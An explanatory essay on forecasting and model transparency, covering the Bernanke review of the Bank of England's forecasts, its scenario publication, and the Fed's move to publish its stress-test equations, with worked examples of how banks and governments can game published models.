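In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. He spent three weeks at the Bank and attended the meetings where policymakers finished the forecast and set the interest rate. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate in recent years, but that those of six other central banks had worsened to a similar degree.

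He was more critical of the Bank's tools. Some of its software was out of date, and years of makeshift repairs had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to produce alternative scenarios. The Bank also relied more than other central banks on a single central forecast to explain its decisions to the public.

Bernanke recommended that the Bank regularly prepare scenarios and publish some of them. These could compare different paths for interest rates, or show what would happen if energy prices jumped or if one of the Bank's main assumptions about the economy were wrong. Published scenarios would also help people learn how the Bank tends to respond to events. A firm could then work out what a rise in oil prices is likely to mean for its borrowing costs.

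The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. But in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses introduced by Aikman and Barwell, the economist Tomasz Wieladek warned that guidance based on scenarios might lead investors to demand a higher return for holding British assets.

### Three scenarios, then two

The Bank of England published scenarios about persistent inflation in May and November 2025. In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, it replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In the Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), inflation peaks a little above 3.5% in the two milder scenarios and above 6% in the third.

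By November, the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% in the middle of 2027, between the milder scenarios and the severe one. That does not make the April scenarios wrong, because each applied only to a particular path for energy prices. But it shows how hard it is to hold a forecaster to account for a set of scenarios, because if the forecaster publishes enough of them, one will probably be close to what happens.

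The Bank of England had gone back to a central forecast by July 2026, and in November it published one alongside two scenarios. In one scenario, energy prices rise sharply again, and in the other, people run short of savings and spend less. The table shows the results from the November report.

| | Central forecast | Higher energy prices | Weaker spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation at the end of 2027 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
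| Inflation at the end of 2029 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Growth in the year to the end of 2027 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Average interest rate suggested by one of the Bank's models, compared with the central forecast | – | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points lower |

The inflation and growth figures all assume the same market path for interest rates, which puts the Bank's rate at about 4.9% at the end of 2027. The Bank says the right policy would probably differ from this path if a scenario came true, so it faces the same difficulty as in 2022. The last row is an improvement because it gives readers an idea of how the Bank might respond.

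These suggested rates also depend on the strong assumption that everyone knows which scenario will happen, as the Bank pointed out in April about similar calculations. Real policymakers have to set rates while they are still finding out.

### When the bank publishes its own path

Some central banks avoid basing forecasts on a condition they don't believe by publishing the interest rates they expect to set. New Zealand's central bank started doing this in 1997, Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. If the Bank of England had done this in November 2022, it would have published a single forecast, with interest rates peaking below 5.25%. That path would still have been too low, but readers would have known it was the Bank's own view.

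Bernanke compared the Bank with all three of these central banks, but according to Today in the Markets' *Ben Bernanke's brutal verdict on the Bank of England*, he avoided saying whether the Bank should publish its own path.

A published interest-rate path can go out of date quickly. In February 2022, Sweden's central bank forecast that it would keep its rate at zero until the second half of 2024. It raised the rate that April because inflation had risen much faster than it expected. A family that had taken the path as a promise and chosen a variable-rate mortgage would have faced much higher mortgage payments than it had expected.

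As a compromise, the Federal Reserve has since 2012 published the interest rate that each of its policymakers thinks appropriate for the next few years, without naming them. Readers can see how much the policymakers disagree, but they can't match an interest rate to the same person's growth forecast, so they can't reconstruct any one policymaker's view of the economy.

When a central bank publishes its own path for interest rates, it is making an ordinary public forecast, and traders will act on it within seconds. If the path is lower than they expected, mortgage rates fall, people borrow more and inflation rises, so the bank may no longer want to keep rates that low. The bank again has to find a fixed point, which here is a path it will still want to follow after markets have reacted. This is easier than finding one for a growth forecast, because the bank sets the rate itself.

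### Choosing a policy and predicting the future

A firm deciding whether to build a warehouse needs to know what demand will be. If a central bank forecasts growth of 0.5% with low interest rates and −0.5% with high ones, the firm still has to guess which rates it will get. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should expect zero growth. But the public's reaction to the forecast may change the chance of high rates, so the firm now has the same problem predicting interest rates that it had predicting growth.

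The central bank chooses the rate, so it doesn't have to guess it. It needs to know only the difference between the two outcomes, which is one percentage point. Conditional results are therefore more useful to a policymaker than to someone trying to predict the economy.

A model that is too gloomy by the same amount at both rates can mislead the firm, but the error cancels out in the bank's comparison. An error at only one of the rates is worse for the bank. Suppose the forecast for low rates is right, but high rates would reduce growth by only 0.4 points instead of the one point forecast. If the bank keeps rates low, the firm gets an accurate forecast, but the bank has overestimated the harm from raising rates and may have kept them low for that reason.

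This kind of mistake is hard to discover, because the bank would see growth of 0.5%, as forecast, and have no reason to suspect the model. The Bank of England raised rates by more than five points before it learned that the increases had less effect than its models assumed. If it had kept rates low, its models might have gone on overstating the effect for years. A new policy can also change how people behave, as Lucas argued, and then even a good record under the old policy is little help in predicting the effects of the new one.

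A central bank can reduce the risk by changing its interest rate in small steps, since it reconsiders the rate every few weeks and can reverse a mistake. A government deciding whether to join a currency union can't experiment this way, so it depends much more on a forecast of what would happen under the option it rejects.

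## What happens when those being judged can see the model?

A central bank wants people to read its forecasts, but a bank regulator has a reason to keep its model private. A bank that knows how the model works can make itself look safer without becoming safer. The US Federal Reserve kept the details of its model of bank losses secret for more than a decade, then published the equations in October 2025.

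### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Every year the Fed runs a stress test, which simulates a severe recession and calculates how much each large bank would lose. Losses come out of a bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders. A bank with $10 of capital for every $100 of loans can lose $10 of each $100 before its depositors and other lenders are at risk.

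The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a recession in which unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Like the Bank of England's scenarios, this recession is an assumption, not a prediction. The Fed combines it with data on each bank's loans and trading positions, and uses separate statistical models to calculate losses and income. From these it works out the bank's capital in each quarter for about two years.

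The lowest point determines the requirement. Suppose a bank has $65 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Its capital ratio is 13%. In the simulated recession, it loses $25 billion and earns $10 billion, so its capital falls to $50 billion and its ratio to 10%. It also plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends over the coming year, which is 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Fed staff, give the formula for what the Fed calls the stress capital buffer:

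buffer = starting ratio − lowest ratio + planned dividends = 13% − 10% + 0.5% = 3.5%

The bank must hold this on top of the 4.5% that every bank needs, so its requirement is 8%, or $40 billion. The very largest banks must also hold a surcharge, and no bank's buffer can be less than 2.5%. If the bank reduced its simulated losses by $5 billion, its requirement would fall by the same amount, and it could lend that money or pay it to shareholders.

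### A better score and a riskier bank

The cheapest way for a bank to reduce its simulated losses may be to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose a bank has $100 million split evenly between assets A and B. The model predicts that A would lose 5% in a severe recession and B would lose 8%, but the reverse is true.

| Portfolio | Loss in the model | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million in each | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
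| $100 million in A | $5 million | $8 million |

The model's two errors cancel out for the original portfolio, so its estimate of the total loss is correct. Then the bank reads the model and moves everything into A. The bank's simulated losses fall by $1.5 million, while its true losses rise by the same amount. If the regulator requires capital equal to the simulated losses, the bank has $5 million to cover a loss of $8 million.

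This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relation tends to break down when a government uses it for control. A common modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Simulated losses were a good measure of this bank's risk until the bank had a reason to reduce them. The law is closely related to the Lucas critique, but is usually applied to people trying to move one particular number.

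Honest managers would also move into A if they trusted the Fed's model more than their own, and would believe they had made the bank safer. If the model were right about A and B, they would be correct, because the same move would cut true losses from $6.5 million to $5 million. Publishing a model gives banks a reason to avoid whatever it rates as risky, which helps when the ratings are right.

A regulator could protect itself by adding three percentage points to every loss rate. The bank with everything in A would then need $8 million, which is enough. But a bank with everything in B would need $11 million to cover a true loss of $5 million, and switching to A would still cut its requirement by $3 million.

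Secrecy doesn't fully prevent gaming either. Suppose the bank knows only its own results. One year it has half its money in A and its simulated loss is 6.5%. The next year it has 60% in A and the loss is 6.2%. Moving a tenth of the portfolio from B to A cut the loss by 0.3 points, so the model's loss rate must be three points lower for A than for B. But the Fed changes its scenarios and models from year to year, which makes this inference much harder.

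### When should a regulator keep its model secret?

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) study a theoretical bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a model's estimate, which may be wrong. The bank would always like to buy the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset would hold up reasonably well. If it does buy the asset and the regulator's estimate is below a pass mark, the bank fails the stress test, has to give up the asset and suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

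If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys every asset that passes, including those it knows are bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to weigh the possible profit against the risk of failing. With a profit of u, a cost of failing of c and a chance p of passing, it buys the asset only if

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

Take a bank that would earn $10 million from a risky loan and lose $30 million by failing. It makes the loan only if it has at least a 75% chance of passing. It has three possible loans:

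| Loan | Value to society if the bank makes it and passes | Chance of passing | Chance of passing an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −$10 million | 30% | 45% |
| Decent | $5 million | 70% | 80% |
| Good | $10 million | 90% | 95% |

With the original test and a secret model, the bank avoids the poor loan but is also too cautious to make the decent one. It makes only the good loan, and society gains $9 million on average. With a public model, the bank makes every loan that passes. The average gain is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = $9.5 million, so publishing is slightly better.

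The regulator can do better still by keeping the model secret and making the test easier. The bank then makes the decent and good loans but still avoids the poor one, and society gains $13.5 million. With the easier test and a public model, the gain is only $9 million. Leitner and Williams prove that, in their theory, complete secrecy always beats complete disclosure if the regulator can choose the best pass mark for each bank.

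But a regulator usually has to set the same pass mark for every bank, and banks differ. One bank may be so afraid of failing that it makes no risky loans when the model is secret. Another may not care about failing and makes every risky loan either way. Publishing the model helps the first bank a lot and makes the second no worse, because it was already reckless. Leitner and Williams find that complete disclosure is better than complete secrecy when banks differ enough.

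They also find that revealing part of the model can be better than revealing all or none of it, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk. The regulator could announce only which assets its model rates very highly. If an asset is not on the list, a bank knows that the model rates it lower, and becomes more careful. The drawback is that the bank will buy the assets on the list even when it knows they are bad.

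This theory fits the Fed's current test only loosely. Since 2020 a bad result has usually meant a larger buffer rather than a failure, so a bank has less to fear from a model it can't see. That weakens the argument that secrecy makes banks much too cautious. But a bank that can't predict its buffer may still hold back from lending, or keep extra capital in case the buffer turns out to be large.

### Do banks adjust to the tests?

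There is good evidence that stress tests affect lending, but much less evidence that banks exploit errors in the models. An earlier draft of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) cites several studies of lending. In one, Kristle Cortés and colleagues found that banks affected by the tests lent less to small businesses and charged them more, mainly when the borrowers were risky. Total lending did not fall, because smaller banks that the Fed didn't test took over some of the lending.

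This could be just what the Fed wanted. A bank that gives up risky loans because they need more capital has become safer, and the test has worked. To show that banks are gaming the test, researchers would need evidence that they moved into assets whose risk the model underestimated, which is hard to collect while the model is secret.

Another capital rule, the surcharge for the very largest banks, is a more direct example. The Fed calculates it with a public formula, and some of the inputs are year-end figures. Three Fed economists, Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende, found in 2020 that these banks reduced their surcharges by cutting back on derivatives in the fourth quarter. Regulators call this window dressing, and it is fairly easy with derivatives, which a bank can cancel or replace quickly, but much harder with 30-year mortgages.

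### How the Fed came to publish its equations

Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its stress-test models. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a post by Leitner and Williams, quotes the Fed governor Daniel Tarullo's warning in 2016 that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system". From 2019 the Fed revealed more, including how its models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios, but still withheld many details. Leitner and Williams point out that even this partial disclosure could lead many banks to copy those portfolios and then suffer the same losses at the same time.

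Banks complained that they could not plan for a requirement they had no way to calculate. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its models to public comment, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*, they argued that the test sets binding capital requirements, so the law obliged the Fed to consult the public as with any other rule. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that the two sides later asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared its changes.

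On 24 October 2025, the Fed's board voted 6–1 for a proposal to publish every model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. The Fed would also ask for comments each year on the recession scenario, and on any important change to the models before using it. A change would count as important if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the ratios of all the tested banks by an average of 0.1 points. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, 0.2 points is $1 billion of capital.

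Aiken and colleagues give several reasons for disclosure. Academics, analysts and banks could find mistakes in the models, and banks could work out how much capital a new line of business would need. Investors could judge each bank's risks better, and the public would have more reason to believe the tests are fair. They also acknowledge two drawbacks. Banks might all come to rely on the Fed's model, and consultation could delay changes while risks built up in areas where the model understates them.

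Michael Barr, who had previously been in charge of bank supervision at the Fed, cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would shift into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and would use temporary hedges (trades that gain when another position loses) that they could not keep up in a real crisis. He also expected banks to keep a smaller cushion above the requirement once they could predict it. A bank that might need anything from 8 to 10% may hold 11% to be safe, but if it knows it will need 9%, it may hold only 9.5%.

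The Fed acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase, but Barr complained that it did not estimate how much this would reduce capital. The package also changed the models. He calculated that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, or roughly $115 billion in total. The Fed's staff expected other changes, mainly to the model of banks' income, to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates, which banks would then have a reason to make optimistic.

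In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' buffers until 2027 so it could correct its models first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this left buffers at outdated levels. In the June test results, banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, according to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. It isn't possible to tell from this result alone whether the banks had become safer. Barr had called the proposed scenario one of the milder ones, but banking groups had said parts of it were implausibly severe.

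The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September, again by 6 votes to 1, with Barr against. According to 鲍 (Bao)'s report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, they are largely the same as the proposals. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results, if the bank took part in both years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

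### What protects a published test?

Some of the new arrangements make gaming harder. Under the proposal, the Fed tests each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 30 September and publishes the draft scenario around 15 October, so a bank can't rearrange the loans being tested after reading the scenario. If the Fed had kept the December date, banks would have had more than two months to do so. The Fed's stated reason for moving the date is to leave time for comments.

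Banks will still have a good idea of what is coming. The equations are public all year. Published guides already cover unemployment and house prices, and the proposal adds guides for seven more parts of the scenario, such as share prices and commercial property prices. In the example, the bank needed to know only that the model rates A as safer than B, and it may do so in almost any recession the Fed would choose.

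Banks with large trading businesses also face a simulated market crash. The final rules give them two different crashes each year and count whichever causes the larger loss. A bank that hedges against a jump in interest rates in one crash could lose money if rates fall in the other. The Fed also proposed a wider range of dates on which it can test trading positions. If the Fed keeps the date secret, a bank that wants to hide a risk has to keep its hedge in place for months, which reduces the risk for much of the year.

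Averaging gives less protection than it may seem to. If a trick lowers one year's result by one point, the bank's buffer falls by half a point in each of two years, so the bank gains as much in total as it would without averaging.

Supervisors can also look for gaming directly. Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision at the Fed when it began to reveal more, said in 2018 that examiners would watch for changes in banks' portfolios that improved the results without reducing risk. Hintze (2026), in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*, quotes both him and Barr, who compared disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The largest banks must also run their own stress tests, so examiners can look for assets on which a bank's loss estimate is much higher than the Fed's. A bank that is buying a lot of those assets may be gaming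 the test. But banks know that examiners will read their estimates, so they may lower them.

Barr would prefer to remove most of the incentive. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025), he wants to separate capital requirements from the test results. Regulation would set standard buffers, and the Fed could require more from particular banks. It could then simulate unusual crises without automatically changing any bank's requirement. But cautious and reckless banks would face the same requirement unless supervisors stepped in, and a bank could object that the supervisors' decision was as opaque as the old models.

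### Budgets that fit the forecast

Governments can also adjust to a model that judges them. In 2010 Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent forecaster, partly because few people trusted finance ministers to forecast their own borrowing. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, chooses a rule for the public finances, and the OBR forecasts whether the government will meet it. Before each budget, the OBR gives the Treasury several confidential drafts of its forecast. The Treasury changes its plans, and the OBR estimates the effect of those changes.

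In October 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised that by 2029–30 taxes would cover day-to-day spending. The OBR forecast that she would succeed with £9.9 billion to spare, well under 1% of the government's revenue. By March 2025 higher interest rates and weaker growth had turned this into a shortfall of £4.1 billion. Reeves announced welfare cuts and other savings, and the new forecast again showed £9.9 billion to spare. The OBR put her chance of keeping the promise at 54%. That July the government dropped most of the welfare cuts after its own MPs rebelled.

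A chancellor who keeps a small margin isn't necessarily gaming the forecast, since spending cuts and tax rises are unpopular and governments want to limit them. But the forecast can influence which policies a chancellor picks. Suppose Treasury officials expect one tax to raise £4 billion and another to raise £5 billion, while the OBR has the two figures the wrong way round. If the taxes are equally unpopular, a chancellor who is £5 billion short will choose the first. The forecast then shows the government meeting its rule, but the Treasury expects it to miss by £1 billion.

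A simpler method is to plan a tax rise and then cancel it, as chancellors did with fuel duty. The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy, and for years that policy was for fuel duty to rise with inflation. Chancellors kept cancelling the increases, so the duty did not rise between 2011 and 2025. Each forecast still included revenue from future increases, which helped the chancellor to meet the rule on paper. Spending plans offered similar opportunities. In January 2024 Richard Hughes, then head of the OBR, told a parliamentary committee that calling the government's spending plans for later years a work of fiction was generous, because nobody had bothered to write them.

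Keeping the OBR's model secret would not have prevented this. Anyone can see that a promised tax rise improves the forecast, and the Treasury needs estimates of what its policies will cost to write a budget. A larger margin helps more, because small changes in the forecast then don't force the chancellor to find new savings. In November 2025 Reeves raised the margin to about £22 billion, and the government decided that the OBR should judge whether the rule is being met only once a year.

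Investors can also react badly when a government doesn't publish a forecast. In September 2022 Britain's chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast, and the government's borrowing costs jumped within days. Investors had no independent estimate of how much the government would need to borrow. That was only part of the cause, because pension funds that had to sell government bonds made the jump much worse. Kwarteng's successor cancelled most of the cuts.

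### Finding errors and exploiting them

Publishing a model helps correct its errors only if the people who notice them report them. In the two-asset example, a bank with a lot of B will complain that the model makes B look too risky, but a bank that has just moved into A has no reason to mention that A is worse than it looks. If the regulator accepts the complaint and lowers B's loss rate to 5%, every portfolio will have a simulated loss of 5%. A bank that splits its money evenly, and has never tried to game the model, will then have $5 million of capital to cover a true loss of $6.5 million.

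Barr called this a one-way ratchet. Academics, journalists and investors who bet against a bank have more reason to report that a model is too lenient, but they rarely have the bank's data on its own borrowers. The Fed can partly make up for this by checking its models most closely in areas where banks don't complain. Two provisions of the Fed's final framework came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

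The Fed's critics often cite an earlier public test. An American regulator used it from 2002 to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of the country's mortgages. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, call it a "fully disclosed stress test that failed spectacularly". The government had to rescue both companies in 2008.

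In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, the same economists blame gaming less than they blame a scenario with too mild a fall in house prices and a mortgage model that the regulator never updated while the rule was in force. Both faults could have occurred with a secret model. Disclosure may have contributed by making the model harder to change, which is Barr's interpretation. But it also gave outsiders six years to notice that the model was out of date, and the regulator still didn't fix it.

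Secrecy also raises a question of fairness, separate from accuracy. A requirement based on a secret equation can cost a bank's shareholders billions of dollars, and neither they nor courts or voters can check the equation for mistakes. This is a strong reason to publish the parts of a model that banks can't easily exploit. A bank needs years to replace its mortgages, and examiners can watch it happen, but it can change its derivatives in an afternoon. The case for unpredictability is therefore strongest for trading, where the Fed has kept the dates somewhat uncertain and added a second market crash.

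Nobody yet knows how much banks will exploit the published equations. They had little to gain in 2026, because the results did not change their buffers. Once results affect buffers again, the Fed can check whether banks are buying more of the assets whose risk its models underestimate. If they are, it can correct the models, but banks will see any large correction too, because the Fed must first publish it for comment.
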